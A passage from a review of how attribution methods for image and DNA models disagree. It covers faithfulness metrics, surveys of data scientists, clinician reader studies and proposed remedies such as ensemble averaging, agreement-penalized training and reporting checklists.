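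The shape of the maps could explain the pattern. Grad-CAM marks a compact blob, and deleting it removes one region completely. Deleting scattered pixels leaves neighbours that carry much the same information, but restoring scattered pixels quickly produces a rough sketch of the whole image. Shape can't be the whole explanation, because on ordinary photographs, also with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score. The network's confidence is probably another factor. A deletion area of 0.9 means that the network stayed about 90% confident on average while its input disappeared, so the order of deletion had little chance to affect the score.

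Kowsar and colleagues average each method's ranks over the six measures and use these averages to recommend methods for each type of network and image. The averages for breast ultrasound are unreliable. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout, so the average counts one result twice. In the main table, gradient saliency comes first for ultrasound on ResNet-50, with an average rank of 3.83. But in the detailed results for the only ultrasound collection, occlusion has that average and gradient saliency is fourth, at 5.50.

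### Whether the tests agree with one another

Guided backpropagation scored highest in the pointing game on two of the nine ultrasound networks. Kowsar and colleagues note that, according to earlier randomization tests, the method's maps can depend little on what a network has learned. These findings are compatible because a method that mostly outlines visible structures will often find a lesion with a clear edge, whatever the network's weights.

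Tests meant to measure faithfulness also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes pairs of criteria that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of its criteria are comprehensiveness, which is how much the output falls when the selected features are removed, and sufficiency, which is how much it falls when only those features are kept. A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. In the three-feature model, suppose one explanation selects $x_1$ and another selects $x_3$. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, while removing $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.3, so $x_3$ ranks higher on comprehensiveness. Keeping only $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.3, while keeping only $x_3$ lowers it by 1.0, so $x_1$ ranks higher on sufficiency.

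A map that contains no information can also score well. One common measure multiplies the image by the map and records how far the network's confidence drops. A map of all 1s leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore often add a second measure that penalizes large marked areas, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that naive maps can be built to do well on both.

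In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined how often such conflicts occur. They ranked 17 attribution methods on several networks and types of data, using 20 measures, about half of which concern faithfulness. For each method, they tested whether its ranks across the faithfulness measures were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, they were in only 44% of network and dataset combinations on average. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports similar conflicts on tabular data.

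The measures may also have been related in the cases outside the 44%, since a test based on about ten ranks can easily miss moderate agreement. The figure varied greatly between methods. For Gradient SHAP, the faithfulness measures agreed more closely than random ranks would in every combination. They did so in a third of the combinations for IG and in none for occlusion, the method behind the one significant gap in Jaheen's primary test.

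## What users and researchers do when explanations conflict

No test reliably shows which of two conflicting attribution maps is right, so people have to settle the conflict in other ways. Many data scientists follow personal rules of thumb. Most genomics papers report only one method, so no conflict appears in them. Studies of clinicians have mostly measured how they are affected by seeing a single map beside a prediction.

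### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for half an hour each. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees worked at three US companies in technology and finance, not in medicine or biology. The researchers recruited them through mailing lists and groups for explainable machine learning, whose members probably compare methods more often than most analysts do.

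The interviewees typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features of an explanation. The table shows which differences they treated as disagreement.

| Difference between two explanations | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Different features at the top | 21 of 25 |
| Opposite signs for a top feature | 19 of 25 |
| Different order among the top features | 18 of 25 |
| Different order for two features of special interest, such as salary and credit score | 16 of 25 |

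Almost all of them (24) said that raw scores from different methods are not comparable, so they didn't count differences in these scores as a conflict.

One interviewee had seen two explanations for a loan refusal. In the first, a bankruptcy counted towards refusal, and in the second it counted against refusal. The interviewee would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. However, both could be correct if the methods used different baselines. An applicant with one bankruptcy is more likely to be refused than an applicant with none, but less likely than an applicant with two.

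### Agreement on photographs

Krishna and colleagues also measured agreement on tables, news text and 1,449 ordinary photographs. On the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and 93% of segment pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was only 0.001, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

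Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments while the gradient methods scored single pixels. The comparison can't confirm this because the methods differed as well as the units. LIME and KernelSHAP may also have agreed because they are closely related methods and used the same ready-made object outlines as segments. On Rafferty and colleagues' mammograms, LIME and SHAP agreed far less, so scoring segments doesn't guarantee agreement.

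The correlation of 0.001 may exaggerate the conflict between IG and SmoothGrad. Networks for photographs usually receive pixel values centred on zero, so about half of the values are negative. IG multiplies gradients by these values, which reverses the sign of many scores. If the researchers ranked signed scores, two maps with their largest scores by magnitude in the same places could still have a correlation near zero.

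### How people choose between explanations

In a separate online study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations. Thirteen came from universities and 12 from industry, and 12 of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending, would give a criminal defendant a high or low score. The network used only seven features, so participants could see the whole explanation at once.

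In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs that disagreed strongly, so this figure doesn't show how common disagreement is.

Asked which explanation they would rely on, participants answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. KernelSHAP was the favourite, chosen 66.7% of the time, while they chose gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

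- 33% cited the general merits of a method, such as its theory, its stability or a more recent publication date.
- 32% said that one explanation matched their intuition better.
- 23% said that LIME and SHAP are better for data in tables.

Participants could have cited a method's theory or its popularity for tabular data without looking at either explanation. Relying on intuition does require looking at the explanations, but it tests whether they are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model. It can also lead people to reject an explanation that reveals something unexpected, such as a network's reliance on the edge of a mammogram film.

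One participant gave a more useful answer, that the choice depended on whether the aim was to compare a person with a baseline or to understand the model's behaviour near the input. As the small models showed, these are different questions and can have different correct answers.

Nineteen participants also described their own work, and 14 of them had encountered disagreement between explanations in it. Seven of the 14 used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite algorithm or the one with the best-documented software. Five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. Thus 12 of the 14, or 86%, used ad hoc rules or were unsure, though with so few answers the 95% interval runs from 57% to 98%. In their summary, Krishna and colleagues describe this figure as 86% of participants, but those 12 people were only about half of everyone in the study.

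### One method per paper

Published genomics papers rarely show such conflicts. Zhou and colleagues searched Web of Science abstracts and found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on explaining machine-learning models in genomics, then used a language model to extract information from the full texts. They report that 86% of the papers used a single explanation method without comparing it with others or justifying the choice. Nearly half judged the explanations by visual inspection, and 2.81% (about 100 papers) tested them with laboratory experiments.

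One of the researchers checked the language model's output for 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% of it. This check is less demanding than extracting the information independently, since people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. The search was also broad, matching any abstract that combined a term such as "SHAP" or "attention mechanism" with one such as "protein" or "gene expression" and a term for machine learning. The results cover all 3,575 papers, which probably include many that don't analyse DNA sequences and some in which attention is just a component of the network. The 86% figure therefore applies to a wide field, not specifically to the attribution maps of DNA models.

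A reader who sees only one map can't tell whether its peaks would still appear with a different method or baseline. Using a single method also makes selective reporting possible. Most papers in the audit described only one to three cases in which the explanation matched known biology, and typically didn't report how many cases the researchers had examined or whether any had failed to match.

A few good examples are easy to find even with a poor method. If a method marks the known motif in only 20% of sequences, a researcher who looks at 20 sequences has a 79% chance of finding at least three successes, enough for a figure. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this problem with two maps from their own benchmark, one with its peak on the known motif and one with its highest scores elsewhere. If a paper printed only the successful map, readers would not know about the other.

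Running more methods doesn't solve the problem if researchers publish only the most convincing map. If each of five methods had an independent 20% chance of marking the motif, at least one would succeed on 67% of sequences. Real methods succeed and fail on some of the same sequences, so the true figure would be lower, but still higher than any one method's success rate. The audit counts only the methods that appear in a paper, so it can't show how often researchers try several and publish only the most convincing result.

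Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 mammography studies and found none that measured how explanations affect radiologists' decisions or workflow. Seven studies measured the quality of explanations on the researchers' own data, and two tested it across datasets or hospitals. Only five of the 14 relied mainly on attribution maps, while six used networks designed to be interpretable and three scored features such as the shape of a lesion.

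The review excluded conference papers, which make up much of the machine learning literature, and preprints without enough detail. Its 14 studies don't include Rafferty and colleagues' comparison of LIME, RISE and SHAP, so a radiologist who relied on the review would miss the main measurement of disagreement on mammograms.

### Clinicians' decisions with a single map

Some reader studies, which measure how clinicians' decisions change when they see a model's output, exist outside that review. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to score 15 mammography examinations on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a score for each breast, and the researchers deliberately made 8 of the 30 suggestions wrong. Some radiologists saw only the suggestions, some could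 also open a heat map, and others could open a heat map and a chart of features such as mass shape.

The number of errors did not differ significantly between these groups, although radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could. Across the whole experiment, they scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the wrong suggestions on the same breasts, so part of this gap may be because those breasts were harder to score.

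A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, marking the areas most likely to look diseased, so the experiment tested plausible pictures rather than the output of an attribution method. It could also have missed a moderate effect, because the 92 radiologists were split across seven groups, four of which were used to test attitudes to AI, leaving only about 13 in each.

*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports that a heat map alone didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on breast lesions in BI-RADS 4, the "suspicious" category. The radiologists also considered it the least useful aid. Their accuracy rose by 2.8% when they saw the heat map together with the model's certainty. Certainty had the most influence on whether they changed a diagnosis, so it may account for most of the gain. The heat maps mainly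 marked the border between the tumour and the surrounding tissue, while the radiologists concentrated on the lesion itself.

A map can also make decisions worse. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Participants first judged each image alone, then with a Grad-CAM map. They later saw the model's diagnosis of the whole examination and its confidence. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, which was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

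| Examinations | Image alone | With the map | With the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 49.2 | 49.2 | 62.6 |
| Model wrong | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Disease or injury present | 62.7 | 58.5 | 70.3 |
| No disease or injury | 47.8 | 48.6 | 53.4 |

The map gave no benefit when the model was right. When disease or injury was present, it significantly reduced accuracy, and students' accuracy fell more than qualified radiographers'. Perhaps some participants saw no convincing bright spot over a fracture and concluded that there was no fracture. The later rise in accuracy may not be entirely due to the model's diagnosis, because by then participants had seen all the images of the examination together. Many also took part on mobile phones, which are far worse than a clinical display for spotting a small fracture.

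*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students about explanations for chest X-rays. On a five-point scale, participants found a diagnosis with a heat map less understandable (2.73) than one with no explanation (3.24). Heat maps also led to more false diagnoses than any other type of explanation. But participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis for each type, so a single difficult image could have produced this result.

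*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* provides a counterexample. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. The study reports that their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. The maps peaked on the lesion in 91% of cases, far more often than the Grad-CAM maps of mammograms did. However, the radiologists always saw the maps on their second reading, so familiarity with the images could explain some of the improvement.

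*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 evaluations by clinicians and finds that attribution maps improved clinicians' impressions of a system more often than their decisions. In several studies, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were linked to improvements in both. The reviewers rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, and this would include the lung scan study.

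### Lower trust and better-placed trust

Trust is well placed when clinicians follow a model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones. A fall in stated trust doesn't show that clinicians are doing this, because a clinician who becomes warier of every prediction will also reject more of the correct ones.

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues report that in their mammography experiment, 23% of the AI suggestions that radiologists agreed with were wrong. Together with the accuracy figures, this roughly implies that radiologists gave the suggested score to 78% of breasts when it was right and to about 63% when it was wrong. An explanation that helped them judge when to trust the AI would widen this 15-point gap, but errors were similar with and without the heat map, so there is no sign that it did.

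In the bone X-ray study, stated trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. A lower rating was reasonable for such a weak model. But participants' accuracy on the examinations the model got wrong was 4.8 percentage points lower after all the feedback than before it, although the drop was not statistically significant. Rainey and colleagues never told participants the right answers, so participants had little to help them learn which predictions to reject.

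Poor maps can also make clinicians distrust a model for the wrong reason. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, radiologists complained that the maps were too broad and marked irrelevant areas. Five of the seven clinicians distrusted the model completely, and the other two tended to distrust it. Their distrust could be justified if the maps were faithful, but unfaithful maps of an accurate model could have caused the same reaction.

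*A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which distrust may have been harmful. The model correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its heat map marked the wrong region. Seven of the eight also kept their original, incorrect benign diagnosis. They might have done so without a map, and the researchers chose the case as an example of an error, so it cannot show how often implausible maps do harm.

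Explanations don't reliably protect clinicians from a bad model either. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) cites a randomized study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' decisions worse, and showing them explanations did not offset the harm.

Many studies measure only whether clinicians say they trust a system. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to higher perceived trust. Higher trust would be bad whenever the model was wrong, and some researchers now measure appropriate reliance separately. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) did this with ten sonographers who estimated fetal age. The explanations in this study were comparisons of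 each image with typical examples, not attribution maps.

None of these reader studies reports what clinicians do when two maps of the same prediction conflict, and there may be no such study yet. The online study by Krishna and colleagues comes closest, but its participants were data scientists, engineers and academic researchers, and it didn't test whether they chose the more faithful explanation. To measure the effect on clinicians, researchers could show them the same cases with one map, two similar maps or two conflicting maps, and include cases that the model gets wrong. If conflicting maps made clinicians reject correct and incorrect predictions equally often, the maps would have lowered their trust without helping them tell which predictions were wrong.

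## Proposed remedies and whether agreement is the right aim

Researchers have tried to resolve conflicts between attribution methods by merging the maps, training networks so that the methods agree, or replacing the network with one that produces its own map. Others accept the conflicts but want authors to report the choices behind each map. Merging and training can raise agreement, but there is little evidence that they make maps more faithful. The main studies tested these two approaches on tables, text and photographs, not on mammograms or DNA.

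### Combining several maps

The simplest remedy is to convert each method's scores to ranks, which puts them on one scale, and then average the ranks for each feature.

Plain averaging gives every method equal weight. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, proposed giving more weight to methods that agree with the others. Let $m_{ij}$ be the agreement between methods $i$ and $j$ on one prediction, and let $r_i$ be the ranks from method $i$. The weight of each of the $n$ methods and the combined ranking are

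$$A_i=\frac1n\sum_j m_{ij},\qquad \bar r=\frac{\sum_i A_i\,r_i}{\sum_i A_i}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper differs. Its weights cancel and leave the plain average, but the published results for AGREE and plain averaging are not the same, so the software presumably used something like the version above.)

Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on eight datasets of tables and text, using LIME, IG, MAPLE (a method based on random forests) and two versions of SHAP. They used each combined ranking to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar known cases. They then measured how well the model predicted. For rankings that explain single predictions, AGREE with their preferred agreement measure beat plain averaging on six datasets, tied on one and lost on one. It had no clear advantage for rankings that describe a whole model.

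AGREE's gains were small. All the scores on the wine dataset are multiples of 1/18, which suggests that the test set had 18 wines and that AGREE's gain there was a single wine. A nearest-neighbour model that ignored the explanations did at least as well as AGREE on six of the eight datasets. The test also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a feature can help predict the true answer even if the network never used it.

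Pirie later dropped agreement as the basis for the weights, explaining in *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* that it reflected the quality of an explanation only indirectly. The newer version gives more weight to methods whose scores change little when the input changes slightly. Pirie judged the combined explanations by infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the input changes. The weighted average and the plain mean did best, ahead of the median and the single most robust explanation. This is better evidence for averaging than the nearest-neighbour test, but Pirie gives no figures.

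In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad merged attribution maps for photographs, giving more weight to maps that overlapped more with the others. They used the Jaccard index to compare the merged maps with outlines of the objects. The merged maps scored 0.77 on birds and 0.78 on general photographs, against 0.72 and 0.71 for the best single method. On underwater scenes they scored 0.55, against 0.74 for Grad-CAM++. These scores measure plausibility. If a network recognizes a bird by its head, a map that also covers the body will match the outline better but be less faithful. Somani and Prasad treat agreement as a sign of stability rather than truth.

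Averaging can't remove an error that the maps share. Suppose a malignancy score depends entirely on a mark at the edge of the film. Maps A and B come from methods that tend to highlight bright tissue, so both rank the lesion first. Averaging them with map C could still rank the lesion first, even though map C is nearly right.

| Region | True share | Map A | Map B | Map C | Mean of A and B | Mean of all three | Weighted by agreement |
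|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film edge | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Lesion | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Nipple | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The mean of A and B gives the lesion 0.6, the same as each map alone. The last column applies AGREE's weights to the scores instead of the ranks, and counts two maps as agreeing if they have the same top region. Each map also counts as agreeing with itself, so A and B get weights of 0.4 and C gets 0.2. The plain mean of all three maps ranks the film edge first, but weighting by agreement ranks the lesion first, because C gets less weight for disagreeing with A and B.

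If each map is the truth plus a shared error and an independent error of its own, averaging more maps shrinks the independent errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. Attribution methods often share errors. For example, gradient saliency and ISM both miss saturated features.

### Training the network so that methods agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, changed the network instead of the maps. Their technique, PEAR, adds a penalty for disagreement to the quantity that training minimizes:

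$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{disagree}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual prediction error, and $\ell_{\text{disagree}}$ falls as the scores from gradient saliency and IG become more strongly correlated. The disagreement term combines the Pearson and Spearman correlations because two sets of scores can have a high correlation on one measure and a low correlation on the other. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on agreement.

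They trained small networks on three tabular datasets on bank marketing, house prices and electricity, each with six or seven features. With $\lambda=0.5$ on the housing data, gradient saliency and IG put 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods that were not used in training. For SmoothGrad and LIME, it rose from 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, to 79%. Accuracy on the electricity data fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

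A network could satisfy the penalty by making every explanation equally uninformative. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. On the electricity data, LIME put at least one of them in its top five for 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and for 9.1% after PEAR, compared with over 98% for random scores. The explanations therefore still separated useful features from useless ones. The test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

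PEAR also made the networks more nearly linear, as one would expect, since the easiest way to make gradient saliency match IG's average along a path is to keep the gradient constant. But linearity doesn't fully explain the improved agreement. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made the networks similarly linear but hardly improved agreement.

This tendency could be harmful in genomics, where features interact. In the earlier model $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$, one copy of a motif is enough. The closest linear formula is $0.25+0.5x_1+0.5x_2$. Gradient saliency, occlusion and IG from zero all give each copy 0.5 for this formula, so they no longer disagree. But the formula predicts 0.75 for one copy and 1.25 for two, and the correct value for both is 1. Sasse and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they changed the training to bring gradients closer to ISM.

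PEAR can't resolve disagreement between explanations of a network that a hospital or laboratory already uses, because it produces a different network. Schwarzschild and colleagues also didn't test whether the resulting explanations help people make better judgements.

### Replacing the explained network

Sengupta and Anastasio, who showed six conflicting maps of one simulated mammogram, avoid choosing between methods by building a second classifier that produces a map as part of its calculation. The idea comes from linear classifiers, in which the pixels' contributions $w_ix_i$ form an image that adds up to the score. For a network with score $f(x)$, they look for an image $T(x)$ with the same property:

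$$\sum_i T_i(x)\approx f(x)$$

They call this image an equivalency map and construct it in four steps:

1. Keep the layers of the trained classifier that extract features from the image, and freeze their weights.
2. Replace the final layer, which turns the features into a score, with a decoder, a series of layers that turns them into an image of the original size.
3. Add up the pixels of that image, each with a fixed weight of 1.
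4. Train the decoder to make this sum match the original classifier's score, by minimizing the squared difference over the training images.

The new network was about as accurate as the original. Both scored 77.8% on simulated mammograms, and on chest X-rays with and without an enlarged heart the new network scored 83.0% and the original 83.3%. When Sengupta and Anastasio retrained the decoder from different random weights, the mammogram maps had a structural similarity of 0.98. In the new network's X-ray maps, an average of 89% of the top 1% of pixels lay inside the radiologists' box around the heart, compared with 84% for the original network with IG and 12% with Grad-CAM.

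Sengupta and Anastasio say they aim only to build an alternative with similar accuracy, not to interpret the original network. Even for the alternative, the map explains only the last step, the addition. The condition on the sum doesn't fix where the scores go. For a two-pixel image with a score of 6, the maps $(6,0)$, $(3,3)$ and $(0,6)$ all satisfy it, and the decoder's design and training determine which one appears. Each pixel of the map also depends on many pixels of the input. A radiologist who wanted to know why a spot on the map is bright would need an attribution method, and the methods could conflict again. Sengupta and Anastasio acknowledge that the map isn't guaranteed to mark the right place, although they saw no such failures in their experiments.

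If a hospital uses the new network for diagnosis, its map shows how the final score adds up. If the hospital keeps the original network, similar scores don't prove that the two networks rely on the same tissue, even though they share their early layers. The hospital could check whether they do by covering a region of the image and comparing how much each network's score falls.

### Reporting rules

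Under reporting rules, authors provide what a reader needs to judge a map, without changing the maps or the network. Along with their DNA benchmark, Zhou and colleagues publish guidelines sorted by effort.

| Effort | What the guidelines ask for |
|---|---|
| Low, for every study | At least three methods of different kinds, with a measure of their agreement; random scores and shuffled sequences as controls; criteria chosen before looking at the maps; results for all test sequences |
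| Moderate | Deletion tests compared with random deletion; separate results for confident and uncertain predictions, for sequences rich in GC or AT, and for different types of region |
| High | Laboratory tests of sites drawn at random from the whole range of scores, registered in advance, with every failure reported |

The low-effort rules would do the most to prevent selective reporting, since researchers couldn't use a few attractive examples to hide a poor average over all sequences. The rule about laboratory tests matters because an experiment limited to high-scoring sites can't reveal important sites that the map missed. Zhou and colleagues' own benchmark lacks the comparison with random deletion that the guidelines recommend.

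Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that concentrates on the mathematical choices behind a map. Authors should state:

1. the model and the exact output they explain
2. the units they score, such as pixels or segments, and any scaling or cut-off
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the remaining error
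8. the result of a test with random weights or shuffled labels
9. a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability
10. the known weaknesses that apply

The entries can be short. Sarpong and Commey's example report for IG on photographs is one paragraph long. It lists a blurred baseline, 200 steps and an integration error below 1%.

Following the checklist would have supplied several details missing from earlier studies. Zhou and colleagues would have reported which baselines they used for DeepLIFT and IG (item 3), and readers would know how much LIME's maps varied between runs (item 7). Item 2 covers cut-offs, but it would also need to include the share of the image marked before readers could work out the chance level of the overlaps on breast images.

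The two proposals differ on how to compare methods. Zhou and colleagues want to use methods of different kinds and treat strong disagreement as a warning. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn little from disagreement unless the methods share their mathematical choices, since methods that compute different quantities need not agree. Before calling a conflict real, they would check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, that the baselines and the definitions of absence match, and that neither result changes with more samples or steps.

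Comparing methods under matched settings helps to find errors in a calculation, while comparing methods of different kinds shows whether a biological conclusion depends on the choice of method. Neither group has tested whether studies that follow its rules reach more reliable conclusions, and an author could complete the checklist for an unfaithful attribution map.

### Claims that rest on one method

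All the attempts to increase agreement assume that disagreement is a fault. The opposing view is that attribution methods measure different things, so disagreement is expected and can be informative, as when occlusion and IG describe separate and combined effects. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, partly accept this view but conclude, more strictly, that a researcher who has used only one method can make claims only about what that method measures. They compare this to statistical significance, which has no meaning unless the researcher names the test.

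Their example is the claim that a network's explanations are stable. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, first adjusting only the last layer and then fine-tuning all layers. For each image, they compared the maps from before and after fine-tuning, using the Jaccard index of the marked areas. They kept only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, so that corrected mistakes couldn't explain a change in the map.

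They did this with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which both combine gradients with the responses of a late layer. LayerCAM gives each cell of the grid its own weight, while Grad-CAM++ gives each filter a single weight. The table also includes the Pearson correlation between the earlier and later maps.

| Network | Jaccard, LayerCAM | Jaccard, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
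|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network by the Jaccard index under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++. A researcher who had used only one of these methods would have recommended a different network depending on which one they chose.

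The reversal is less sweeping than Elangovan and Ting suggest. ResNet50V2 came last both times, so only the top two networks changed places. The averages also give extra weight to rare classes. Tuberculosis makes up 4% of the test images but 53% of the weight, and it accounts for InceptionV3's entire weighted lead with LayerCAM. When every image counts equally, InceptionV3 leads by only 0.019 with LayerCAM but still trails by 0.127 with Grad-CAM++. Pneumonia was the only class in which the top two networks changed order.

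Elangovan and Ting don't discuss how the correlations strengthen the argument. By correlation, ResNet50V2 was the most stable network under both attribution methods, although they describe it as unstable under both. InceptionV3 had the highest overlap under LayerCAM but the lowest correlation, which could happen if its maps marked large areas that overlap regardless of the pattern inside them. A claim about stability therefore has to include both the agreement measure and the attribution method.

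Elangovan and Ting advise preferring networks like DenseNet201, whose stability scores were similar under LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Results from two such closely related methods can show that stability doesn't depend on the network alone, but they aren't enough to support this advice. The scores compare each method's maps with its own earlier maps, so the two methods could have marked different parts of the lung and still received the same score. Stability may not be desirable here either, since fine-tuning improved InceptionV3 far more than DenseNet201, and a faithful map should change if the network starts to use different evidence.

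Their proposal for regulators needs less evidence. They want manufacturers of medical AI to name the attribution method when they apply for approval, and to revalidate the explanations if they change the method. Otherwise, a device approved with one kind of map could reach hospitals with another that nobody had evaluated.

### When strong disagreement should stop a study

Under the genomic guidelines, researchers should stop if methods strongly disagree or do little better than random scores, because the explanations are probably unreliable. The guidelines set no threshold for strong disagreement.

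Zhou and colleagues' benchmark shows how the rule could protect a user. For SP1 and TBP, maps from the benchmark's most accurate model almost never covered the known binding sites. A biologist who mutated the top-scoring letters in one of these maps would usually have missed the site. The methods disagreed on these factors, so the rule would have prevented a wasted experiment.

But in this benchmark, low agreement didn't distinguish useful maps from useless ones. Agreement was low for all five factors, including CTCF, where the typical map from every method covered more than half of the known site. Following the rule would have meant stopping that study too, and discarding maps good enough to guide an experiment.

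A single poor method can also trigger the rule. Suppose four methods agree with one another at 0.8 and a fifth produces noise that agrees with none of them. The fifth lowers the average pairwise agreement from 0.8 to 0.48. With three methods, the minimum in the guidelines, one that produces noise lowers the average from 0.8 to 0.27. Researchers should therefore first check that every method beats a random ranking in a deletion test and explains the output in question, and then look at each pair separately. The Categorical Jacobian would fail the second check.

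Correct maps can also trigger the rule. In the model with two copies of a motif, occlusion and IG were both correct but ranked the features in opposite orders. A biologist who stopped there would miss the most useful finding, that either copy is enough. In the averaging example, by contrast, the rule would have let the study continue with two wrong maps, because maps A and B agreed on the lesion.

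It would be safer to stop making the claim but keep investigating. To find out whether the model relies on a motif, the biologist can run it on the sequence with one copy of the motif removed, and then with both removed. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require the maps to agree. Stopping the investigation as well makes more sense when nobody can run the model again, or when the next step is an expensive experiment and no such check has supported the map.
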